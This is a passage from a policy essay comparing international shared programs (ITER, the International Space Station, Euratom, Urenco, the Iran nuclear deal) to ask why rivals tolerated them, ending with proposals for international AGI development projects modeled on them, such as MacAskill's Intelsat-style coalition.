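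When the members signed in 2006, they expected ITER to start operating in 2016 and to cost about €5 billion to build (CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*). They later moved the start to 2020 and then to December 2025. Under the 2024 schedule, experiments with hydrogen and deuterium begin in 2034 and those with deuterium-tritium fuel begin in 2039, four years later than in the 2016 plan. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* puts the extra cost at $5.2 billion.

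The total is hard to pin down because each member pays its own suppliers. The Congressional Research Service values the American contribution from 2007 to 2023 at more than $2.9 billion, or about 9% of the international cost, which would put the whole project at around $32 billion. American auditors at the GAO tracked the estimates for their country's share:

| Year of estimate | Cost of the American share | Completion |
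|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $1.122 billion | 2013 |
| 2008 | $1.45–2.2 billion | 2017 |
| 2013 | $3.915 billion | 2023 |

A high cost estimate was enough to make the United States leave ITER in 1998. After the country rejoined, the estimate more than tripled, but Congress reaffirmed American participation in 2020. Work for American companies probably helped, but leaving had also become expensive, because a member that withdraws still owes its full share of the construction cost. Members can now give notice only after the agreement has been in force for ten years.

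In June 2026 the ITER Council was still using the 2024 schedule (ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026)). Assembly is running ahead of that schedule. Workers lowered the sixth of the nine sections into place on July 28, almost six months early, and the last section reached the site in October.

The treaty may expire before ITER reaches its main goal. It lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down, unless the host state agrees to fewer. Experiments would therefore end in 2037, two years before ITER is due to start using deuterium-tritium fuel. The council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by October 2036, so any member, including Russia, could block an extension.

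### Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU suspended Russia from its main research programs, including Euratom's. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, suspended Russia's observer status. Russia remained a full member of ITER, much as it did of the International Space Station. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026), which appears in Romanian as Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, lists the parts Russia supplies, including one of the large magnet coils that shape the hot fuel and gyrotrons, which heat the fuel with electromagnetic waves.

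In 2025 three members of the European Parliament asked whether the EU would phase out its dependence on Russia's participation in ITER. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, answered that the rules let members leave but do not allow them to be expelled. Every party, including Russia, would have to ratify an amendment. Europe itself cannot leave, because the withdrawal article excludes the host.

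Elena Lapenko, of the Ukrainian group DiXi, argues that ITER gives Russia access to dual-use technology and that ITER's legal immunities weaken sanctions. She rejects the claim that nothing can be done, citing CERN as proof that institutions can act if they want to. But CERN had an easier choice, since it could suspend an observer without breaking up its membership. Her concern about dual-use technology is more serious, because Article 20 limits what Russia may do with the technology but provides no inspectors to check.

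Russia's ties with ITER have grown closer since. In June 2026 ITER signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian state research center, to cooperate on exchanging scientific information and training staff. Russia's science minister visited the site in July. On December 3 Sputnik, citing the institute's head, reported that Russians would hold several posts in ITER's management.

### What rivals had to fear

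ITER provides little evidence about whether sharing a program protects it from sabotage, because it never faced the difficult tests that the Iranian program did. When France and then the EU threatened to build the reactor without the other partners, the dispute was over the site, and no government appears to have treated a purely European reactor as a military danger.

ITER is better evidence that rivals can keep working together through a war once they have agreed to. The members depend on one another's parts, and none can remove another. They also gave up little, because the agreement lets each run its own fusion program alongside the shared one. A joint project meant to replace national efforts would require them to give up much more, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI.

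The expectation that nobody would win soon is weakening. In February 2026 an IAEA database listed 66 private and 116 public fusion projects, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire*. Sehila Gonzalez de Vicente of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told Euronews that scientific cooperation will probably shrink to allies and trusted partners as countries and companies protect commercially sensitive technology.

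## The International Space Station: Russia included, China excluded

Russia remained a partner in the International Space Station (ISS) after 2022, as it did in ITER. The station is an orbiting laboratory with modules belonging to the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries. Construction began in 1998, and crews have lived aboard since November 2000. The station had a closer link to weapons than ITER, because companies that can launch people into orbit can also build missiles. The United States brought Russia in partly to influence what Russian companies sold abroad. It has kept China out, and China now runs its own station.

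### A station planned for allies

In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan told NASA to build a permanently crewed station and invited friends and allies to take part. Canada, Japan and nine European countries signed an agreement in September 1988. By 1993 the station, then called Freedom, had no hardware in orbit and little support in Washington. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) recounts that several of President Bill Clinton's advisers wanted to cancel it. Clinton ordered a cheaper design, and that June the House of Representatives approved the station's budget by one vote, 216 to 215.

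Russia had experience that NASA lacked, having run the Mir station since 1986. It was planning a successor, Mir 2, but could barely afford it. In March 1993 the heads of the Russian Space Agency and of Energia, the company that led Russian human spaceflight, wrote to NASA that merging Mir 2 with NASA's planned station could save "billions of dollars". A panel reviewing the new design of NASA's station then recommended an orbit that Russian rockets could reach. A year later, with Russia in the project, the House approved the funding by a margin of more than 100 votes.

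It is less clear that Russia made the station cheap. Russia's shortage of money delayed Zvezda, one of the first modules, by about two years. Congress had appropriated roughly $35 billion for the program by 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Space Stations* (2005).

Clinton also wanted to help President Boris Yeltsin, whose opponents in parliament were trying to remove him. A joint station would bring Russia hard currency and preserve a symbol of its great-power status.

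The third motive was to keep Russian rocket engineers occupied. As the Soviet Union collapsed, American intelligence agencies warned that hostile governments might hire its weapons scientists. Energia and Khrunichev, the two companies that stood to gain most from a joint station, also built military spacecraft and missile parts. One specialist quoted by Logsdon and Millar suspected that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger to attract Western money.

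### The rocket engines for India

Before Russia could join, it had to settle a dispute with the United States over an export contract. Glavkosmos, a Russian trading company, had agreed to sell India's space agency two rocket engines and the technology to make more. The United States said the sale violated the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which exporting countries limit sales of missiles and missile technology. In 1992 the US government imposed trade sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian agency.

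Russia, which was not a member of the MTCR, replied that these engines were hard to convert for weapons. This was a reasonable argument, because the engines burned extremely cold fuel that boils away in storage, and a military missile usually has to be ready to fire at short notice. But a country that learned to make them would also learn much about large rockets.

Yeltsin suggested that Russia might cancel the contract if the United States made up the lost income. American officials answered that a role in the station and access to the market for launching commercial satellites should be enough. They could control that access because most communications satellites contained American technology and needed an American export license to reach a Russian launch site. They also threatened sanctions against more Russian organizations.

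On July 15, 1993, Russia agreed to follow the MTCR's rules and withhold the manufacturing technology, though it would still deliver finished engines. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) reported that in return, the United States would begin talks on commercial space ventures.

On September 2, Vice President Al Gore announced that Russia would join the station, and the United States agreed to pay Russia $400 million for work on the joint program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* puts the potential value of the Indian sale at $400 million too. The money was officially for services, but it looks much like the compensation Yeltsin had asked for.

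The United States had settled most of this with Russia before it formally consulted its partners in October. The partners joined the United States in inviting Russia on December 6, and Russia accepted on December 17. The deal delayed India's program, but India developed its own engine, which first put a satellite into orbit in January 2014.

### Did membership change what Russia sold?

In December 2000, Logsdon and Millar brought together specialists on Russia and security policy to judge the results. NASA paid for the exercise, and one of the ten people invited had helped design the policy.

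Most of them thought the station had improved the conduct of the Russian space industry. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export control department and rejected a contract with Taiwan. Hardly any of the main Russian companies working on the station had been publicly implicated in serious export violations. Companies without such work were more likely to seek customers that worried the US government. But companies with Western contracts also had less need of those customers' money, so it is hard to separate the station's effect from that of the companies' finances.

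One participant thought the policy did little against proliferation, because it reached only a small part of the rocket industry and the basics of ballistic missiles were fifty years old. Another said that China's Shenzhou spacecraft was clearly an upgrade of Russia's Soyuz, and that the United States had failed to notice how far cooperation between Russia and China had gone. If so, Russia was helping China even though Russia's new partners had excluded China from the station.

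Congress set a firmer condition in the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which became law in March 2000. The act restricted what NASA could pay the Russian space agency, or organizations under its control, in connection with the station. To lift the restriction, the president had to determine that Russia was working to prevent the spread of weapons technology to Iran, and that neither the agency nor those organizations had recently supplied any. The law made a few exceptions, including one for crew safety.

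Congress soon loosened the restriction because NASA depended on Russia. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 grounded the rest of the fleet for more than two years, and Russia's obligation to carry American astronauts without charge was due to end in 2006. In November 2005 Congress exempted payments for the station until 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA’s Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* notes that the decision to retire the shuttles in 2010 had made NASA even more dependent. Congress extended the exemption in 2008 and again later.

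From the last shuttle flight in July 2011 until a SpaceX capsule carried a crew in 2020, astronauts could reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz, and NASA eventually paid more than $80 million a seat. The United States had its greatest leverage in 1993, when Russia needed money and had not yet joined. Once the station relied on Russian spacecraft, a ban on payments would have hurt NASA at least as much as Russia.

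### Separate modules under one agreement

Fifteen governments signed the station's current agreement on January 29, 1998. It took effect on March 27, 2001, according to the U.S. State Department's *Space Station* (1998). The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) includes the agreement's text as a schedule.

Under Articles 5 and 6, each member owns the modules and equipment it provides, and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own citizens aboard. Urenco's shareholders, by contrast, own its plants jointly. For patent purposes, an invention made in a station module counts as made in the country that registered that module. The United States leads overall management and coordination. Members aim for consensus, and separate agreements between their space agencies set out what happens when they cannot reach it.

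A member earns the right to use the station by contributing to it. Russia keeps the use of its own modules. Europe and Japan each keep 51% of the use of their own laboratories and give up the rest, mostly to the United States, in return for power, transport and other services. Members may barter or sell their shares.

The agreement also limits what the partners learn from one another. They must normally share the data needed to fit the modules together and run them safely, but no government has to hand over anything its export laws forbid. Detailed design and manufacturing data can carry restrictions on who may see it and for what purpose. A Russian engineer could therefore learn how an American module connects to the others without learning how to build it. This resembles Urenco's black-box arrangements, except that each partner has secrets to protect.

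Article 1 reserves the station for "peaceful purposes", but Article 9 lets whoever provides a module decide whether a planned use of it is peaceful. The United States has long held that military research can count as peaceful, and its Defense Department has flown experiments on the station. The agreement does not provide for inspectors. Crews from rival countries live and work together, so each side can see much of what the other does on the station, but not its military work on the ground.

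### Two segments that need each other

Any member can withdraw from the station agreement with a year's notice. If Canada withdraws, it must make sure the United States can keep using the Canadian robotic arm, and the United States must compensate Canada. The agreement requires no such handover from Russia, whose modules are among the station's foundations.

Russian thrusters and cargo ships have performed most of the maneuvers to raise the station's slowly decaying orbit and avoid debris. American solar panels supply much of the electricity, including some of what the Russian modules use, and American gyroscopes normally keep the station pointed the right way. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026), at least one person from NASA and one from Roscosmos, which replaced the Russian Space Agency, must be aboard to operate the station.

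Russian officials have nevertheless threatened to leave several times.

| Date | Threat | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea | Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin says Russia will not extend operations beyond 2020 | In 2015 Russia backs operations until 2024 |
| February 2022, as Russia invades Ukraine | Rogozin, now head of Roscosmos, asks who will stop the station from falling if sanctions end cooperation | Russian ships go on raising its orbit |
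| July 2022 | Yuri Borisov, Rogozin's successor, says Russia will leave after 2024 | In April 2023 Russia commits to 2028 |

The Kremlin dismissed Rogozin on July 15, 2022, and NASA announced a new agreement with Roscosmos the same day. Russians would fly on American spacecraft and Americans on Soyuz, so that both segments would still have someone to maintain them if either country's spacecraft were grounded. Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС* reports that the two agencies have extended the agreement to 2030. Dmitry Bakanov, the current head of Roscosmos, says the Americans requested the extension.

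Other space projects suggest that the partners' physical dependence on each other helped the partnership survive, though habit or prestige might also explain it. In March 2022 the European Space Agency suspended its Mars rover mission with Russia, and Russia stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States. Ending those arrangements was costly, but it did not leave any partner with only part of a space station. If Russia left the ISS, it would also have nowhere to send its cosmonauts until it built a replacement.

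The United States has since become less dependent on Russia. An American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022, and SpaceX's Dragon did so in 2024.

### Leaks and retirement

Each side is also exposed to faults in the other's equipment. Air has been leaking from a tunnel in Russia's Zvezda module since 2019, and NASA and Roscosmos disagree about how dangerous this is. When Russians open the tunnel, crews close a hatch between the Russian and American segments and stay on their own sides.

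In early June 2026 the leak grew to two pounds of air a day. Roscosmos planned to cut away a bracket to reach a suspected crack, but NASA thought the cutting could put more strain on the structure, according to ETV Bharat's *Air Leak Concerns On Space Station Briefly Prompt Astronauts To Take Shelter* (2026). On June 5 NASA ordered five of the seven crew members into a docked Dragon capsule in case they had to leave. Roscosmos postponed the work that day. The United States sets the station's overall safety requirements, but Russia is responsible for maintaining its own modules, so NASA could not simply take over the repair.

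The two governments extended the partnership despite the dispute. In July 2026 Bakanov announced that they would operate the station through 2030, two years longer than he had said in August 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that they have a joint program for winding down flights late in 2030. NASA has hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will then push the station into a remote part of the Pacific.

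The station's operations may be extended again. In late October, Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said that Moscow was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *International Space Station operations may be extended until 2032*.

Neither Russia nor the United States plans another station as closely integrated as this one. Russia expects to launch the first module of its own station in 2028. NASA wants to become a customer of privately owned stations, and in October 2026 it asked companies for proposals by December 8. The talks in July did, however, cover shared technical standards for future stations.

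### China and the Wolf Amendment

China has never been a member of the International Space Station partnership. In 2007 one of its vice ministers for science said the country hoped to take part, and in 2010 the head of the European Space Agency supported the idea, but the United States did not invite China. Under the 1998 agreement, any member can keep another country out, because every member must consent before a non-member uses a laboratory, and adding a new member would require amending the agreement.

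In April 2011 Congress went further by adding the Wolf Amendment to a spending law. It barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorized it. The amendment was named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia congressman who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA and objected to China's espionage and human rights record. Congress has renewed the ban regularly, and later versions let NASA proceed if it certifies that a project will not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses.

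Security concerns gave the United States some reason to treat Russia and China differently. Russia put a civilian agency in charge of space cooperation in 1992, whereas China's armed forces run its human spaceflight program. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of acquiring American missile and space technology, and in 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. But Russian space companies were also closely tied to the military. Russia was poor in 1993 and already had the expertise NASA wanted, so the United States had less to lose and more to gain from including Russia than from including China.

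### Would China have built a station anyway?

China launched the first module of its Tiangong station in April 2021, ten years after the Wolf Amendment, and sent a crew that June. The dates of its earlier decisions mostly suggest that exclusion did not drive China to build the station. Chinese leaders approved a human spaceflight program in September 1992, more than a year before the ISS partners invited Russia. They planned to develop a crewed spacecraft, then a small laboratory, and finally a permanent station. They formally approved the station itself in September 2010, seven months before Congress passed the amendment.

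Those dates rule out the Wolf Amendment as the cause of the program's start, but they don't rule out the longer policy of exclusion, because a government may approve a plan and still drop it when a cheaper option appears. Russia dropped its plan for Mir 2 in the 1990s, when the station's core became the ISS's Zvezda module, and it let Mir fall into the Pacific in 2001.

China, though, would probably have built its own station even as a member of the ISS. Russia merged its station with NASA's because it could not pay for one alone, while China's budget was growing and its leaders wanted to show what the country could do. China had spent the 1990s developing its own crewed spacecraft and flew its first astronaut in 2003. Even Russia, after almost thirty years in the partnership, is preparing a national station again. Membership might have delayed China's station or made it smaller, and exclusion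 gave Chinese engineers a reason to develop every part at home.

By excluding China, the United States also lost some influence over who works with China in orbit. In 2019 China and the United Nations chose nine experiments for Tiangong with participants from 17 countries, and in 2025 China agreed to train Pakistani astronauts to fly there. If the ISS retires before a commercial station is ready, countries that want to send people to an orbiting laboratory may have to ask China.

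### What the station made acceptable

Nobody has attacked the ISS, but nobody has attacked single-country stations such as Mir and Tiangong either. Rivals have had little reason to fear a modern space station. The Soviet Union put a gun on a station in the 1970s, but uncrewed satellites turned out to do most military work better and more cheaply.

The partnership made it acceptable for the United States to do business with the Russian rocket industry. American officials who had feared the industry's exports licensed satellites for launch on its rockets, paid it for spacecraft seats and trusted it with astronauts' lives. The United States thus treated the industry as legitimate in its conduct as well as its words. To gain this acceptance, Russia had to give up its sale of technology to India.

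The acceptance did not extend to military space programs. Article 2 of the station agreement leaves members' other activities in space untouched, and no member gave up its missiles or military satellites. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites in a weapons test, scattering more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The seven people aboard the station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their spacecraft.

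## What the accepted programs had in common

Rivals came to tolerate most of these programs, though not all in the same way. The table compares the eight programs from the point of view of the states whose acceptance was in question, which are listed in the first column.

| Program | Owner and operator | What those states could see | What they gained | What they could block | After an exit or seizure | Outcome |
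|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (Soviet Union) | An international authority, for the dangerous plants | Foreign plants, after opening its own territory | Know-how and plants, at a late stage | Little, since it expected to be outvoted | Similar plants elsewhere would let others keep up | Refused |
| Euratom (Soviet Union) | National owners ran the plants; Euratom owned the fissile material | The IAEA's conclusions | Assurance about West Germany | Little beyond its voice in the IAEA | Host keeps the plants | Opposed, then tolerated with an IAEA audit |
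| MLF (Soviet Union) | NATO members jointly, with an American veto on firing | Nothing assured | Nothing | Nothing | Members might change the voting rule | Refused |
| URENCO (Soviet Union) | Three partners in equal shares | The IAEA's conclusions, from 1977 | Nothing directly | Nothing | Host keeps the centrifuges | Tolerated |
| IAEA fuel bank (countries without enrichment) | The IAEA, with Kazakhstan as host | Published stock and rules | Fuel as a last resort | Only what their votes on the IAEA's board allowed | Host has uranium it cannot enrich | Accepted, with no promise to forgo enrichment |
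| Iran's enrichment, 2015 deal (United States, Israel) | Iran | The IAEA's detailed reports | About a year's warning | United States: sanctions relief. Israel: nothing | Iran keeps machines and skills | United States joined the deal, then left; Israel never accepted it; both later attacked |
| ITER (its members) | Seven members together | Work on site | Contracts and inventions | Decisions that need unanimity | A member that leaves still owes its share | All joined |
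| Space station (Russia, China) | Each member owns its modules | Russia: work aboard. China: what is public | Russia: money and prestige. China: nothing | Russia: much of the station's steering. China: nothing | Neither half works well alone | Russia joined; China built its own |

Rivals joined programs when they had little to fear from the technology itself. If the technology could quickly yield weapons, they stayed out and at best tolerated the program.

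### Seven explanations and their worst cases

Moscow accepted some programs that were close to weapons. It let Urenco go ahead with machines that can make bomb material, and under NATO's two-key arrangements it even tolerated actual warheads on West German soil. Distance from a weapon therefore does not fully explain which programs were accepted, although it fits the contrast between the MLF, which would have consisted of nuclear missiles, and ITER and the space station, which could not have armed anyone quickly. Distance does seem to affect how much else a rival demands, since ITER's safeguards are far lighter than Urenco's.

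Outside verification helped settle the Euratom dispute. But inspectors were still working in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025. They had been reporting a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and accurate reports don't reassure other countries when the findings are alarming. In 1946 the prospect of foreign inspectors was one of the Soviet objections.

Sharing the benefits did more to recruit members than to reassure outsiders. It helped bring Russia into the space station, but Moscow tolerated Euratom and Urenco even though it got no fuel or profits from either. Nor did benefits persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, although it owned part of Eurodif and later received several offers of foreign fuel.

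Moscow had no seat or veto in Euratom or Urenco either. Having a seat or veto did not keep the United States in the Iran deal. It left within three years, even though it could bring back UN sanctions against the wishes of every other party, which was more power than any other rival in the table had.

The strongest explanation is that the program, or a treaty attached to it, restrained a state the rival feared. Moscow accepted West German reactors and centrifuges together with a West German promise not to build bombs. In a review collected in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that the NPT was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Moscow did not criticize India when it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

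Israel's rejection of the 2015 deal is the hardest case for this explanation. The deal restricted Iran severely, but only for a time. The Baruch Plan would have restrained the United States too, but only in its final stage, and the American veto in the MLF might not have lasted. A rival apparently wants restraint that starts early and looks likely to last. Every program close to a weapon that Moscow tolerated placed some restraint on West Germany, whether or not international inspectors were already verifying that restraint.

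Mutual dependence may explain why Russia stayed in ITER and the space station after 2022, but not why the Soviet Union tolerated Euratom and Urenco, which did not need its help to run their plants. Dependence makes it harder for governments to leave a partnership they have already joined, so it better explains why partnerships last than why they begin.

The balance of power may also make a program matter less to rival states. Nuti thinks the superpowers turned to nonproliferation largely because each had become able to devastate the other, which gave both a reason to stabilize Europe. But the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, so the MLF would hardly have changed the military balance, and Moscow still refused it. Israel, too, was concerned about Iran's centrifuges despite having nuclear weapons.

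### Inspection that also helps an attacker

The Soviet objection to inspectors is an example of a wider problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show it how to attack. They use this trade-off between transparency and security to explain why states pay for arms races when a deal could give them the same balance of power more cheaply. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect it.

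They set this out in a model with two states. One can arm in secret, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming itself. In each period the secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ, which rises if inspectors are allowed in. For a deal to deter cheating, this must hold:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The factor δ discounts the future. The left side of the inequality is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, counting both failed attempts that the monitoring state detects and successful ones, which become known at once. The right side is the expected gain from cheating,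 less its cost. The inequality sets a minimum for τ. The faster a state can arm, or the more the weapons would change the balance of power, the more monitoring the deal needs.

Openness also has a maximum, because inspectors may learn where the defenses are weak or where a leader sleeps. Beyond that maximum, the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use what it had learned. A deal is possible only if the minimum level of openness is no higher than the maximum. If inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, a state could open itself completely without risk, so the model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

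Coe and Vaynman take their most striking evidence from Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether admitting the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

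Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could see them. They made no such agreement on aircraft or armies, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspection would reveal how far its military stocks had run down, and that France would then stop believing in the British guarantee against Germany.

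The American-Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles suggests how inspectors can check compliance without exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled on narrower access, which included a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

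The trade-off fits the Baruch Plan well, since the survey of Soviet uranium could have shown American bombers what to target. It also helps explain why Euratom could turn away a Soviet inspector and why inspectors follow an agreed route through Urenco's halls. Coe and Vaynman apply it to the 2015 Iran deal, which provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases might have helped the United States plan a strike. Since the 2025 bombing, Iran has had more reason to fear inspection, even though its rivals need more of it.

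A neutral inspector can ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state has complied, as long as neither side thinks the other has infiltrated the inspectorate. The IAEA filled this role between the Soviet Union and West Germany, but Iran no longer trusts it to do so.

The theory explains less when the fear is not about hidden weapons, as with the MLF. Even harmless inspection might not have won Stalin over if he had already decided to build a bomb. Coe and Vaynman claim that the Iraq war would have been avoided without the trade-off, but they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, which raises a similar doubt.

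Domestic politics can also matter. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that social unrest or a change of leader creates uncertainty that can make arms control possible. West Germany had a new government when the Euratom compromise took shape, and the missile treaty came after Gorbachev took power.

### Two superpowers and everybody else

Moscow's toleration of Euratom and Urenco was linked to the NPT, so the reasons states accepted that treaty matter here. Some scholars see it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed, and others as a grand bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman combined the two views in a 2015 article, which Maddux and the other reviewers discuss. On their account, the superpowers could have pushed for the treaty in the 1950s, but each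 preferred to help chosen allies get nuclear weapons. Both saw the drawback of this policy once France and China had become difficult allies. They then colluded, partly in private, to make the remaining holdouts comply. This was feasible because most states complied willingly and only a few had to be coerced.

Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany among the allies that the United States coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programs. Nuti agrees that the superpowers colluded but doubts that France and China were the main reason, because Moscow had always worried most about Germany.

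Smaller countries also had their own reasons to join. In *The Nuclear Club*, the historian Jonathan Hunt traces the treaty to a proposal Ireland's foreign minister made at the United Nations in 1958. Mexico, which had helped negotiate a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, pressed for changes to the NPT in 1968 that would help countries new to atomic energy catch up. Most of the 124 states then in the UN had little prospect of making a bomb, and many wanted someone to restrain a larger neighbor that could build one. Fifty-five countries signed on the first day. India stayed out, and its delegate said his government could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid" but not one in peaceful development.

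This evidence makes "collusion" a poor description of the treaty as a whole, but it does not refute Coe and Vaynman, whose theory needs a willing majority. Ireland and Mexico help explain why the treaty was popular, while superpower pressure is the more likely reason that Euratom's members accepted an outside audit.

The great powers have no such agreement about Iran today. The 2026 NPT review conference ended without consensus, and the London research group BASIC names the dispute over Iran as a major cause. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that rivalry among the great powers is eroding the cooperation the system relied on.

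### What eight cases can prove

Eight cases is a small sample, and they are less independent than the table makes them look. With Euratom, the MLF and Urenco, the Soviet government faced the same question of a West German bomb, and the NPT talks dealt with much of it at once. A different West German leader might have changed all three outcomes.

Governments also choose what to share, and they are more willing to share a fusion experiment than a weapons laboratory. Shared programs would therefore have a peaceful record even if sharing did nothing to protect them. The table contains no dangerous plant that two hostile great powers ran together.

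A rival may leave a program alone for reasons that have little to do with how the program is organized. The political scientists Bas and Coe model a state that monitors another's nuclear program but cannot see it clearly. If the two have no deal, the monitoring state attacks only once a bomb seems imminent. For years, it would look just like a state that had accepted the program.

Zaidi and Dafoe face the same difficulty with the Baruch Plan, where one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend weighing the outcome less than how participants reasoned and responded to information. By that standard, Khrushchev's private remark in 1963 that he could live with NATO's nuclear sharing if a treaty bound West Germany is better evidence than the fact that nobody attacked Euratom.

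Euratom and the MLF were both shared among Western governments in the same decade, and both involved the same rival, the Soviet Union, and the same feared state, West Germany. Moscow accepted Euratom but not the MLF, so sharing alone cannot explain its decisions. It may have objected to the MLF simply because the missiles were too close to being used, but its tolerance of the two-key arrangements makes German co-ownership the likelier objection.

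The American treatment of Russia and China in space is a weaker comparison. Russia dropped its plan for a national station and China did not, but their different finances could explain most of that. Since neither country's station invited attack, the comparison is relevant to whether membership restrains a rival, but not to whether it prevents sabotage.

The most useful comparison is Iran before and after its nuclear deal broke down, because Iran's is the only program that rivals are known to have sabotaged. The country, its enemies and most of the plants stayed the same. The known attacks resumed only after Iran broke the limits, not when it lost American approval. This suggests that the limits were the main protection, though the evidence covers only a single year.

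## Proposals for shared AI projects modeled on these programs

Several researchers have designed international projects to build frontier AI, and most of the designs borrow from an older program. They differ most in how they treat a rival power. An early design would have let the rival join. Later ones leave China out of the founding group, or leave out both China and the United States.

### One body for everyone

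In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside whether a moratorium was politically feasible and what rules would enforce it.

Such a consortium would be close to the Baruch Plan's international authority and would have the same advantage, since any frontier training run outside it would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But the Baruch Plan ran into trouble over who would give up their advantage first, and because the Soviets expected to be outvoted. A consortium would have to settle whose laboratories close first and whether the United States and China could each veto decisions. The odds are better than in 1946 in one respect,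 because China is closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union then was in atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that rough equality between the powers might have helped the Baruch Plan.

Later writers considered including China and decided against it. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) calls a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies, which he thinks is more feasible than a United Nations project and less likely to stall in the Security Council. He acknowledges that a UN project would be more legitimate and that leaving China out creates a risk of racing or conflict.

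### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organization that ran the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar had argued for this model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and imposing a system on those countries would have undermined that goal. In 1964 it agreed on interim terms with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. The network covered every continent by 1969.

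| | Intelsat, 1964 terms | Intelsat, 1973 terms | MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Who manages the work | COMSAT, a private American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Competing projects by members | No regional systems | Possible through a set procedure | No frontier training without the project's approval |

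MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves Taiwan out of the group to make China more likely to join later. The eight founders other than the United States would share 15% of the equity. Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to other governments and to companies, though companies would not vote.

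The United States could settle most questions with its own votes. Major decisions, such as when to release model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Without the founders' agreement, the United States could carry a two-thirds vote by itself if companies bought the whole 23% and only equity with voting rights counted. It would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. The draft treaty attached to MacAskill's note keeps the two-thirds vote but omits the requirement for the founders' agreement.

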